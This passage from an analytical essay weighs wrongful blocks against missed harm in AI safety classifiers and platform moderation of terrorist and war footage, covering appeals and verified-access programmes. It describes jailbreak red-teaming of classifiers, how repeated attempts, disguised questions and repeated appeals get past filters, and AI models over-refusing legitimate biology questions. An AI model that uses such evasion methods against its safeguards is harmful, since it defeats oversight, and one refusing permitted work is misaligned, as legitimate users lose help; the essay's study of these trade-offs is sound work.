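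Removing propaganda from a platform usually only makes it harder to reach. The Independent's *Isis videos targeted by artificial intelligence that can detect propaganda* reported that ASI's John Gibson admitted the company's £600,000 tool would not stop Islamic State from using its own websites or Telegram, though it could make the videos "harder to find". The group's supporters used more than 400 platforms in 2017, 145 of them for the first time in the second half of the year. Removal from one platform still protects people who would have come across the video there by chance, but it does much less to stop a committed supporter.

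### When a weaker model answers instead

Falling back to a weaker model makes a wrongful block less harmful, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the weaker model gives a legitimate user 90% of what the stronger one would have given, a wrongful block does a tenth as much harm as without a fallback. If nothing else had changed, the operator could lower its threshold from 0.01% to 0.001%.

But the attacker also gets an answer from the weaker model. If that answer gives the attacker 90% of the stronger model's help too, the block prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the threshold returns to 0.01%. A fallback justifies wider blocking only when legitimate users lose a much smaller share of the stronger model's help than attackers do.

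School biology meets this condition, because an older model can explain natural selection well but may not be able to help design a virus. Professional virology usually does not, because Anthropic sends those requests to Claude Opus 5 for its lack of some of Fable 5's biological ability, and a vaccine researcher may need the same ability that an attacker would want. For that researcher, the fallback is closer to a refusal. Where software returns an error instead of switching models, as Claude Code did, the fallback does nothing to reduce the harm of a wrongful block.

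### Attackers who try again

A legitimate user who gets blocked often gives up, but an attacker may try again. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would reduce that chance to 18%, but an attacker who makes 500 attempts would still almost certainly get through.

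Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, and one whose account gets banned may have to start again. Clymer and colleagues therefore argue for measuring effort as well as recall. In their proposal, a developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many they obtain in a given time. A second group of testers measures how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that to the first group's time. It then estimates how many would-be attackers are willing to spend that long.

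Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers on every target question, after 27 hours on average. When a single classifier read questions and answers together, testers found only one, which took 100 hours. Anthropic had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations, so the newer design made attacks harder without more refusals on that measure, but it cost about 50% more to run.

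Disguising a question to evade a classifier can also make the model's answer worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two disguises of the kind attackers use, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Measured recall overstates a classifier's protection when attackers can try repeatedly, but it also leaves out some protection that bans and poorer answers provide. These effects could partly cancel out, but only testing can show which is larger.

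Another attempt to post propaganda is often another copy of the same video. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) reports that after the Christchurch attack, people uploaded at least 800 visibly different versions of the footage to Facebook. Lowering the threshold may catch more altered copies, but it will also catch more news reports that use the footage. Adding the new versions to a hash list would usually be better, because it catches them without making the classifier more likely to flag similar material.

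### Harm of unknown probability

The rule is hardest to apply to catastrophes that have never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that reports of AI-related incidents are still too scarce for reliable statistics. Analysts have to rely mainly on the judgement of experts, who disagree with one another.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the annual chance that one person or a very small group would start an epidemic by engineering a virus. If AI taught many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped attackers plan, that chance would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any safeguards. The 90% range for the higher death figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so its low end is below the central estimate without AI help. A panel of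 experts and forecasters put the rise at 2,000 to 8,000.

A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gave similar results. The median estimate among its 46 experts was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both studies rely on people's judgments about something nobody has observed.

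Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. The invented provider, with 50,000 wrongful blocks a day, makes about 18 million a year. If its filter prevented all the additional deaths, the benefit would be roughly $5,500 per wrongful block. If it prevented only 1% of them, the benefit would be about $55. A student who loses five minutes suffers much less harm than that, while a laboratory that loses a week suffers much more. These figures are averages, so they can't justify the last extension of a wide block, which prevents the least harm per wrongful block.

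Uncertainty about how bad a miss would be tends to lower the threshold. If a miss is equally likely to be 1,000 or one million times as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should use the average, about 500,000, because the rule adds up expected harms. The larger estimate determines almost all of that average. Anyone can therefore push the threshold down by imagining a terrible enough outcome, and the filter can end up blocking almost everything.

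Estimates for cyberattacks are no more certain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared estimates from human experts with those from AI models simulating experts. In one ransomware scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger, sometimes more than ten times the models'. When the threshold is low, a tenfold change in the harm from a miss changes it about tenfold.

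### The case for precaution

Anthropic defended its almost complete block on biology at Fable 5's launch by arguing that misuse in the field "could potentially be catastrophic". It also cited US intelligence agencies, which judged in 2026 that several states probably still run biological and chemical weapons programmes. The strongest reason for precaution is that a company can learn from wrongful blocks more easily than from missed harm. When a filter is too wide, users complain and the company can retrain it, as Anthropic did in August. The company may not discover that a filter is too narrow until someone releases a virus and starts an epidemic that cannot be undone.

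This is a good argument for starting with a wide filter in biology, though only if the company does narrow it later. The argument is weaker for most computer security, because finding software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers. Anthropic accepts the security profession's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm. A wide block would leave some flaws unrepaired. The argument is stronger for attacks on power stations or medical devices, because these could kill people and information about them is less useful to defenders.

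A cautious platform would act quickly against a livestreamed attack, because others may copy it. But deleting war footage can also be irreversible, so the platform would hide the video and keep the file.

Precaution also needs a limit, because blocking medical research leads to deaths, and nobody can measure that harm precisely either. One way to set a limit is to cap wrongful blocks in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes a "legitimate-access budget" for biology assistants. The operator tests which settings interfere with no more than 20% of legitimate questions, and chooses the strictest one that meets this limit with statistical confidence. If no setting qualifies, the operator has to say so.

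Mahato found that two Claude models had already exceeded this budget before any additional filter ran. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33% of the legitimate biology questions and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. In a later test with 104 pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, two systems built on Opus interfered more often with the adversarial ones. Both still failed the test, because their true rates of interference with harmless questions could have been as high as 41% and 52%.

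A budget spares the operator from estimating how much harm a catastrophe would do, but it still implies a judgment about how many wrongful blocks an extra catch is worth. With a limit of 0.5%, the invented provider could choose the lower threshold and accept 22,500 wrongful blocks for each extra catch, and someone should have to say whether that is worthwhile.

### Proportionality and the choice of errors

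Courts in most democracies use a proportionality test when rights conflict with other interests. A restriction must serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary, and a more serious restriction needs a stronger justification. Douek argues that platforms should openly apply this approach to moderation, because they already balance interests and choose which errors to prefer.

In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its filters then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements kept running. Critics could always find examples of both kinds of error. Douek thinks they should instead ask what error rates are acceptable, and whether Facebook should risk blocking some volunteers to remove most of the banned advertisements quickly.

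Proportionality also favours measures between leaving something up and taking it down. A platform can put a warning over a video, limit its circulation or hide it in one country. For war footage, any of these would often prevent much of the harm while keeping the evidence available. Similarly, an AI developer can have its model answer only part of a question, or have a weaker model answer it.

Under this test, Fable 5's launch filter was hard to justify if Anthropic could have trained a narrower one in time. The company said it could not, which would make the filter easier to justify. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy is more proportionate by design, because it treats ransomware, penetration testing and routine debugging differently.

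The main objection to weighing wrongful blocks against missed harm is that they have no common unit. Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice, compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek accepts that the problem is serious, and adds that private companies lack both the expertise and the public mandate to balance interests for everyone. But a company that refuses to compare the two kinds of error still has to set a threshold, and that threshold implies a comparison that outsiders can't examine.

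A company may also excuse negligence by saying that some errors are inevitable. In 2020 Facebook failed to remove a militia page that had called on people to take weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the page's event 455 times, 66% of all event reports that day. Outsiders can tell an acceptable error rate from a broken system only if the company discloses enough about both. The Home Office's figures were incomplete, but they at least included a detection rate, which Anthropic did not publish for its August biology classifier.

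### Blocks that a benefit elsewhere cannot justify

Some people reject the expected-cost rule for speech altogether. In the invented example, 526 people lose legitimate access for each harmful request the weaker classifier catches. An overall gain to the public does not answer their complaint that they did nothing wrong. Criminal courts similarly acquit people who are probably guilty, because they consider convicting an innocent person much worse than letting a guilty one go free.

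American free-speech law takes a similar position. Douek quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely's summary that "false-positives are not to be tolerated". A US court can strike down a law aimed mostly at unprotected speech if it also covers too much protected speech.

Douek replies that no legal system guarantees a correct decision in every case. Hundreds of hours of video arrive every minute, so a platform can avoid all wrongful removals only by removing nothing, and the victims of threats and terrorism have rights too. This reply is convincing against an absolute ban on errors, but less so against a narrower rule that forbids certain actions without human review, such as closing an archive's channel or destroying the only copy of a video. A platform can follow that rule and still use filters to hide videos temporarily.

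The rights argument is strongest for political posts and war footage, particularly when a government orders the removal. The US First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and American platforms have speech rights of their own. In biology and cybersecurity, an AI developer that refuses a request is usually withholding a service, not stopping the user from speaking, and it is hard to claim a right to the most capable model's help. Users have a better claim when a model refuses them more often because of their language or dialect, since their complaint is about unequal treatment.

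### Why one threshold will not do

The rule gives very different thresholds for different uses, as the following made-up harm scores show. One unit of harm is the inconvenience to a student of having to reword a question.

| Request or item | Cost of a wrongful block | Harm that a correct block prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed help with a dangerous virus | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
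| Help finding flaws in software | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| War footage that resembles propaganda | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If an operator used a 1% threshold for all three, it would allow virus requests almost 1,000 times as likely to be harmful as the first row permits. It would also remove war footage that was 98% likely to be legitimate. People will dispute how harmful each mistake is, but changing any one of these estimates tenfold would still leave the thresholds far apart. A single threshold would make sense only if the mistakes were similarly harmful, which is implausible when one may contribute to an epidemic and another leaves a video on one of 400 platforms.

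Thresholds should also differ within each field, just as Elkan's bank treats a $100 payment differently from a $10,000 one. A question about giraffes and a request to alter a virus are both biology, but a wrong answer to the giraffe question would harm nobody.

The Home Office cited research that a third of links to Islamic State propaganda appear within an hour of its release, and most within two hours. A platform could therefore use a low threshold for a few hours after an attack, when removal prevents the most harm, then raise it and restore the videos that score below the new threshold.

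## Appeals and verified access

A filter will block some legitimate videos and requests wherever the operator sets its threshold. An appeal lets the person affected ask for a second decision. With verified access, the operator checks in advance who somebody is and what they do, then relaxes part of the filter for them. Social media platforms have offered appeals for years, while AI developers have so far relied more on verification.

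### The steps of an appeal

A complete appeal has six steps. The platform tells the uploader that it has removed a video, gives a reason and accepts a complaint. A second reviewer then assesses the video. If that reviewer disagrees with the removal, the platform restores the video, and its engineers correct whatever caused the mistake. In 2018 a group of organisations, academics and campaigners published the Santa Clara Principles, which set minimum standards for what Human Rights Watch calls meaningful due process.

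In 2017, YouTube's automated software erased the channel of Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen-journalist who recorded air strikes and jihadist takeovers. He could not appeal because, according to The Star's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war*, Islamic State had executed him three years earlier for documenting the war. A clear notice and a careful second reviewer would not have helped, because YouTube needed a complaint from the channel's owner.

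Uploaders who can complain often don't know what to say. When YouTube cited a video from the Qasioun news agency for "spreading violence", the agency could not tell whether YouTube objected to the fighting, a flag or the caption, so it had to guess what to explain.

Anyone else who needs the material usually has no right to complain. In May 2020, Human Rights Watch sent Facebook, Twitter and Google links to the 619 missing items cited in its own reports and asked only for access to copies. These items made up 11% of the social media posts and videos it had cited since 2007. Twitter replied, Facebook sent a short email that left most of the group's questions unanswered, and Google had not responded by the time the group published its findings. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had let journalists or independent groups see removed material without also reposting it.

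A second reviewer helps most when the first one misapplied a sound rule. If the rule itself is flawed, the second reviewer may make the same decision, as probably happened with Middle East Eye's Egyptian video. Even a successful appeal may restore a news report only after people have lost interest in it.

Platforms are most likely to neglect the last step, which is correcting the filter. A wrong hash can stay in GIFCT's shared database even after one company has restored the video. In July 2020, 16 civil society organisations complained to GIFCT that the database was growing without transparency or any remedy for improper removals. Human Rights Watch thought small companies would probably block every match automatically because they could not afford to review each one.

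### Facebook's appeals in early 2020

Facebook's figures for January to March 2020 are old, but they separate material it restored after an appeal from material it restored without one. The counts below come from Human Rights Watch.

| Category | Removed | Appealed (share of removals) | Restored on appeal (share of appeals) | Restored without an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 (2.9%) | 22,900 (12.7%) | 199,200 |
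| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 (1.9%) | 119,500 (24.9%) | 1,500 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million (13.5%) | 63,600 (4.9%) | 1,100 |
| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 232,900 (5.0%) | 57,300 (24.6%) | 11,300 |

Facebook restored 222,100 items it had removed as terrorist propaganda, equal to 3.5% of the number it removed. It restored about nine in ten of them without an appeal. In the graphic violence category, which matters just as much for war footage, nearly every restoration followed an appeal.

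The 199,200 restored items may have had a single cause. One faulty hash or a software bug can remove thousands of copies of a harmless item, and when a company finds the fault it can restore them all at once. If that happened here, the next quarter's figure could be very different. Some of the restored items may also have been removed before January. The 3.5% therefore can't be read as the share of that quarter's removals that Facebook reversed, let alone as the filter's false positive rate.

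People's willingness to appeal is a poor guide to whether they are right. Users contested hate-speech removals about seven times as often as removals for graphic violence, but won only a fifth as often. Real propagandists have little reason to appeal and may open a new account instead. Innocent people may also choose not to appeal, especially if they fear that contesting a terrorism label will draw police attention.

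### Rights of appeal in Europe

In the European Union, the uploader's rights depend on why the material was removed. If an authority ordered the removal under Regulation 2021/784, the uploader can challenge the order in the courts of the country that issued it. If the order came from another EU country, the company or the uploader can also seek a quicker review by the authority in the company's home country. They must ask within 48 hours of receiving the order or the information about it, and the authority must decide within 72 hours.

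If a company removed the material because of "specific measures" that an authority required, it must accept a complaint and answer within two weeks. In either case, the company must tell the uploader about the removal and, on request, explain it or supply a copy of the order. An authority can delay this explanation for six weeks for public security reasons, and then for another six, so an uploader could wait 12 weeks to learn why a video was removed.

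Most removals result from companies' own rules and filters, and the Digital Services Act covers these removals too. Suppose a platform's classifier removes the researcher's lecture because it includes 40 seconds of Islamic State film. The platform must send the researcher a statement of reasons that describes the facts, identifies the rule, discloses any use of automation and explains how to challenge the decision. Unless the platform is small, it must also let the researcher complain for free for at least six months, and it may not leave the decision on the complaint to software alone.

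If the complaint fails, the researcher can take it to a certified dispute body outside the company. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If it decides in the researcher's favor, the platform pays the body's fees, but the body cannot force the platform to restore the lecture. The researcher can also go to court.

These rights would have helped many of the Syrian groups that lost channels in 2017, if the rights had existed then and applied to those groups. They would not have helped Al-Mutez Billah, because he was dead and the Act lets a non-profit organisation complain on a user's behalf only if the user authorises it.

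Few people use the remedies against removal orders. FRA found practical obstacles to seeking a remedy and limited incentives to try. An uploader may have to hire a lawyer in another country to defend a post that took two minutes to write, and can easily post it elsewhere instead. Companies have little reason to contest orders on the uploader's behalf. According to FRA, smaller companies in particular are likely to defer entirely to the issuing authority's expertise, although that authority is seldom a court. When neither the company nor the uploader objects, no judge examines the decision, as happened with all of the roughly 330 Dutch orders.

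A promising improvement, according to FRA, would be to build information about remedies into PERCI, the Europol system that helps authorities use the regulation. The uploader would then be more likely to learn about the removal and the right to appeal at the same time.

Facebook and Instagram users who have lost an appeal to Meta can also ask the Oversight Board to take their case. The Board's decision on the individual post binds Meta. The Board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided, but those cases aren't representative of Meta's removals. The Board accepts only a tiny fraction of requests and chooses important or difficult ones, and Meta sometimes admits its mistake as soon as the Board shows interest.

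The Board can do more good by getting a rule changed than by restoring a post. In 2024 it advised Meta to stop removing posts merely because they used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", for people on the company's list of dangerous individuals. Meta had asked for the advice, so nobody had to win an appeal first. The company agreed to narrow the rule, which could protect people who would never have complained, including those who did not know that the word had triggered the removal.

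### After an AI model blocks a request

When a Claude Fable model's filter blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user normally sees a notice that the system has switched models, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic publishes which subjects can trigger a switch. Software that uses the model directly gets only a code. The server still reports that the request succeeded, so a program that doesn't check the code can treat a block as an answer.

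A blocked user can edit the message, try a weaker model or press "Send feedback". For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* directs developers to a support team and suggests logging blocks to find patterns. Anthropic uses such reports to improve its filters, but it doesn't promise to reconsider the block that prompted a report.

A wrongly blocked user may have to pay for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier stops before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. Anthropic intends the charge to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and applies it only to the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

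Losing an account is much more serious than losing one answer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. A toxicologist who keeps triggering the filters could therefore lose their account as well as the answers to those questions.

No EU law clearly gives users a right to contest an AI model's refusal. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply to platforms that spread users' material to the public, which a private conversation with a model does not do. EU data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that somebody needs for their livelihood might qualify, but blocking a homework question almost certainly would not. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when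 high-risk systems contribute to certain decisions about them, such as hiring decisions, but this does not cover refused questions. Blocked users therefore depend mostly on what the developer chooses to offer.

### Verified access for security work

Anthropic's main offer to security professionals is its Cyber Verification Program. In April 2026 this was a form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, for people whose legitimate security work the filters had blocked. On 6 October the company split the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", although anyone can still use those models to review code and fix known flaws.

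The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page that the company has updated several times.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
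| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, for up to 25 people | None |

Approved users get looser filters on Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Claude Mythos. Some uses remain blocked in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The biology filters also stay in place, so approval does not help a hospital's security analyst who asks about virology.

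An individual applicant needs a physical identity document and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its registration details and confirm that it protects its accounts with multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login methods and bans long-lived access keys.

Verification confirms who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account six months later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen or misappropriated credentials from business customers. An attacker who steals a verified account also gets its looser filters. Anthropic therefore monitors verified accounts and, by default, requires their holders to let the company keep their data.

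Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by the filter in the morning and approved by Anthropic within three hours. In July, Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. After the October expansion, an early version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page gave a target of seven business days for all applicants. The company later set separate targets for each tier.

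A consultant hired to break into a bank's network faces a longer wait. Their firm first needs Red Team Access, which has a two-week target, and then a separate approval to work for customers, which takes about another week. The whole process takes about three weeks if Anthropic meets both targets. A firm that has already been through it can start at once, but one that discovers the block halfway through a job may have to finish it with another tool.

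Applicants who don't qualify for a higher tier may still get a lower one. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the published procedure offers no other appeal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Approved users have something close to a real appeal. An applicant at Fintable posted the approval email, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), which links to an escalation form for suspected false positives. The user first checks that the approval covers the account and the task, then submits the details, and Anthropic's staff review that particular block. A student or hobbyist outside the programme has only the feedback button.

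Most accounts of the programme's outcomes come from applicants whom Anthropic accepted. Münch reports in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* that approval let his security company's research team use the models for work they block by default. Such accounts show that the programme can unblock legitimate work. They don't show how often Anthropic rejects legitimate applicants, and a rejected firm has little reason to publish a blog post about it.

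### Biology and other developers

Verified access in biology came later. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it still limited professional biologists to its Opus models. Anthropic said it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program for Claude Mythos 5.2, which by default requires Anthropic to keep their data for 30 days.

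How much a scientist gains from approval depends on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of general scientific research and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The scores differ only because Fable's safeguards intervene in some tasks. For designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos, 85.1%. A physicist may therefore never notice the filters, but a protein designer without approval may find the best public model of little use.

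OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who had enrolled in it, describes applying to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* and calls the two programmes similar. A security professional accepted by both can use one company's model when the other company's filter wrongly blocks a request.

These programmes cover hacking and biology, so none of them would help the human rights investigator whose model refused to translate 21 passages of testimony describing torture. She would also hesitate to join a programme that required an outside company to keep her witnesses' words. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store their monitoring data in cloud systems they control, which might resolve her concern about storage but would not get the testimony translated.

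### Who can get verified

Critics object that verification favours large institutions, which is largely true of the more powerful tiers. Red Team Access requires background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic and devices that the organisation controls. A bank probably has all of these already, while a three-person firm would have to set them up.

Anthropic has made some allowance for small firms. A testing firm qualifies with any one of several credentials, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm that has none can qualify by showing that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent work. A skilled tester who works alone without a registered business can get at most Defense Access.

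A public reputation also seems to help. AppSec Santa suggests that early applicants got in because of published work that Anthropic could connect to a particular organisation. This would favour conference speakers over people whose employers forbid them to publish. Some officials who enforce the EU's terrorist-content rules showed a similar preference for institutions they recognised.

In October Anthropic said it considered an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, because verification protects nobody if a hostile government can take over the account. But a defender in an authoritarian country, who may face more dangerous attackers than most, could then be refused because of a government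 they did not choose.

Lowering the standard for everyone would make it easier for criminals to pose as small security firms. It would be better to let trusted people vouch for legitimate outsiders. Anthropic already does something like this in its plan for academic scientists, which lets a verified lab head add the lab's other researchers. A professional body could vouch for independent testers in the same way, and lose that right if it was careless.

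A less obvious drawback of verification is that it exempts the professionals best able to recognise and explain a wrongful block. Once their own work gets through, they have less reason to complain, and the filter can keep making the same mistake with everyone else. A developer that relies on verification therefore still needs an appeals process.

### What a working appeal would need

Users can appeal an AI block only if they can see it, so an appeals process cannot cover hidden safeguards like the one Fable 5 had at launch.

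The user also needs a reason, though developers can reasonably object that a detailed one can help an attacker. If the filter identified the phrase that raised the score, an attacker could keep deleting phrases until the request got through. But someone who asks how to alter a virus learns almost nothing from being told that a biology filter blocked the request, so a developer can safely give everyone the category. In most cases it could also disclose whether the trigger was in the question, the answer or an attached file, which would save honest users a lot of guessing. Without that information, a user may keep rewording a question that was never the problem, since Anthropic's filters check memory and search results as well as messages. The developer can reserve finer detail for verified users, whom it can identify if they misuse it.

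Speed is harder to provide. An appeal that takes two weeks is tolerable for a deleted archive if the platform keeps the files, but it is useless to someone in the middle of an experiment. A slower and more accurate classifier could recheck a contested request within seconds. If it confirmed the block, the user could send the exchange to a human reviewer. Human review intrudes on private conversations, but here the user would request it, and the Cyber Verification Program already requires human review of automated flags by default.

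The cost of that review depends on how widely the filter blocks. At its higher threshold, the invented provider with 10 million requests a day wrongly blocks 5,000 of them. If users appealed 3% of those blocks, roughly the appeal rate for terrorist propaganda on Facebook, reviewers would have 150 cases. At ten minutes each, these would take 25 hours, or about three shifts. At the lower threshold, the provider wrongly blocks 50,000 requests, and the same appeal rate would require about 31 shifts. Both figures could be much higher if attackers also appealed or if appealing took only the press of a button. A duty to answer appeals would therefore give a developer a financial reason to narrow its filter, whereas at present the blocked users bear nearly all of the harm from wrongful blocks.

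Attackers could also exploit reviewers' mistakes by appealing repeatedly. If a reviewer wrongly released 2% of harmful requests and each decision were independent, an attacker who appealed 50 times would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with about 6% for an attacker limited to three appeals. Limiting appeals per account would help, as long as attackers could not easily open new accounts. For the most dangerous requests, such as detailed help with a virus, a developer could reasonably refuse to release anything on appeal and direct the user to verification instead.

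People other than the user also need a way to complain. A platform could let an investigator, an archive or a dead uploader's family request a review, perhaps while the video stays hidden from the public. With AI models, the patients and witnesses affected by a refusal rarely know about it, so individual complaints would accomplish little. Professional groups could complain for them. A medical society might submit a hundred rare-disease questions that a model had wrongly refused to answer and explain why doctors need the answers. The developer would then have to respond to a pattern of refusals that no single doctor could see.

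Finally, upheld appeals have to change the filter. If reviewers find that the classifier blocked a question the rules allow, engineers can add that question to the training examples. If the rules themselves forbid too much, someone has to rewrite them first. The Next Web reported that Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite its biology rules. A developer should add only appeals that a person has checked, since attackers could otherwise flood the system with disguised harmful requests and train the classifier to allow them. It should also test the retrained classifier on harmful requests before using it, because each new exception may let some of them through.

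Retraining a filter on appeals can bias it, because the people who appeal are likely to be confident, fluent in the developer's language and sure that they have done nothing wrong. A filter that learned only from them would improve fastest for the users who are already best able to deal with a wrongful block, so developers also have to look for wrongful blocks among people who never complain.

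## Measuring harms that nobody sees

In June 2020, YouTube deleted more than a dozen videos by Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist who had spent years filming protests, bombings and daily life in Idlib, Syria. He did not appeal. YouTube restored 17 videos after the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about his account, and a spokesman admitted that the company had removed them in error, according to the foundation's story in the Taipei Times (2020). If no reporter had asked, YouTube's records would not have shown that these removals were mistakes.

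Statisticians speak of a selective labels problem when a decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-welfare hotline, where staff learn the outcome of a call only if a worker decides to take the case further. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers patients who have had a cardiac arrest. If doctors stop treatment because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

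A filter creates the same gap, because each case has several potential outcomes and we observe at most one. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes this problem and uses synthetic data to compute what would have happened under the other decision, which an operator with real users can't do.

Still, unlike a bank, a filter's operator can review its decision later and judge whether the blocked video or request broke the rule, provided it kept a copy. But no reviewer can tell whether the video would have helped to convict a commander, because that depends on what other people would have done with it. Counting wrongful blocks is therefore much easier than measuring the harm they do.

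### Why the usual counts mislead

A count of appeals misses everyone who did not notice the block or chose not to contest it. About nine in ten of the items that Facebook removed as terrorist propaganda and then restored in early 2020 were restored without an appeal.

Public complaints depend on publicity. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) describes a form that researchers posted on 23 May 2021, during the fighting in Israel and Palestine, asking Arab users for posts that Facebook had deleted. One of the researchers had about 10,000 followers, other users shared the link more than 1,300 times, and 588 responses arrived within two weeks. At the time, a campaign to give Facebook's app low ratings was attracting media attention. The form is a good way to collect examples of what Facebook removed, but it can't give an error rate, because people who had lost nothing had no reason to respond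 and one person could fill it in many times.

Fallback rates count justified and wrongful blocks together, and they can also fall because the filter has driven people away. Suppose biologists send 10,000 of a provider's one million daily requests, and the filter blocks half of those requests and 0.05% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.55%. If half the biologists leave, the rate falls to 0.30%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

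### Comparing saved copies with what is still online

The Syrian Archive can detect removals that nobody contests, because a script checks each month whether the originals of the videos and posts the archive has saved are still online. The counts below come from Human Rights Watch. The archives' figures date from June 2020, and the last row shows what Human Rights Watch found in April 2020 when it checked the posts and videos it had cited in its own reports since 2007.

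| Collection | Items | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |
| Human Rights Watch, cited links | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |

By March 2021 almost a quarter of the Syrian Archive's YouTube collection had disappeared, according to an AFP report carried by the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. The BBC's *AI: War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* (2023) later reported that Mnemonic, the archive's parent organisation, had saved more than 700,000 images before they disappeared from social media. That figure can't be combined with the 15 million items in Rights CoLab's count to calculate a loss rate for 2025 or 2026, because the two numbers refer to different dates and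 may not count the same things.

All these figures measure how much content disappeared, including some items that uploaders took down or hid themselves. For example, the US-led coalition in Iraq started taking its air-strike videos off YouTube in January 2017. A script that checks for missing videos every month would record those removals the same way it records a classifier's mistakes.

Even when a platform removes content itself, a filter may not be involved. In October 2025, YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups, Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, along with more than 700 videos. The lost material included footage related to the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, according to The Express Tribune (2025). In *YouTube Quietly Erased More Than 700 Videos Documenting Israeli Human Rights Violations*, Valdez and Mazurov (2025)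 attributed the deletions to sanctions imposed by the Trump administration, which means a more accurate classifier would not have prevented them.

Older collections also lose more of their content. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) found that users or the platform had deleted 12% of posts within 26 days and 20% within 215 days. Syrians began uploading footage of their war several years before most of the Yemeni footage existed, so age may explain part of the gap between 21% and 14%. A fair comparison would take videos uploaded in the same month and check them after the same interval.

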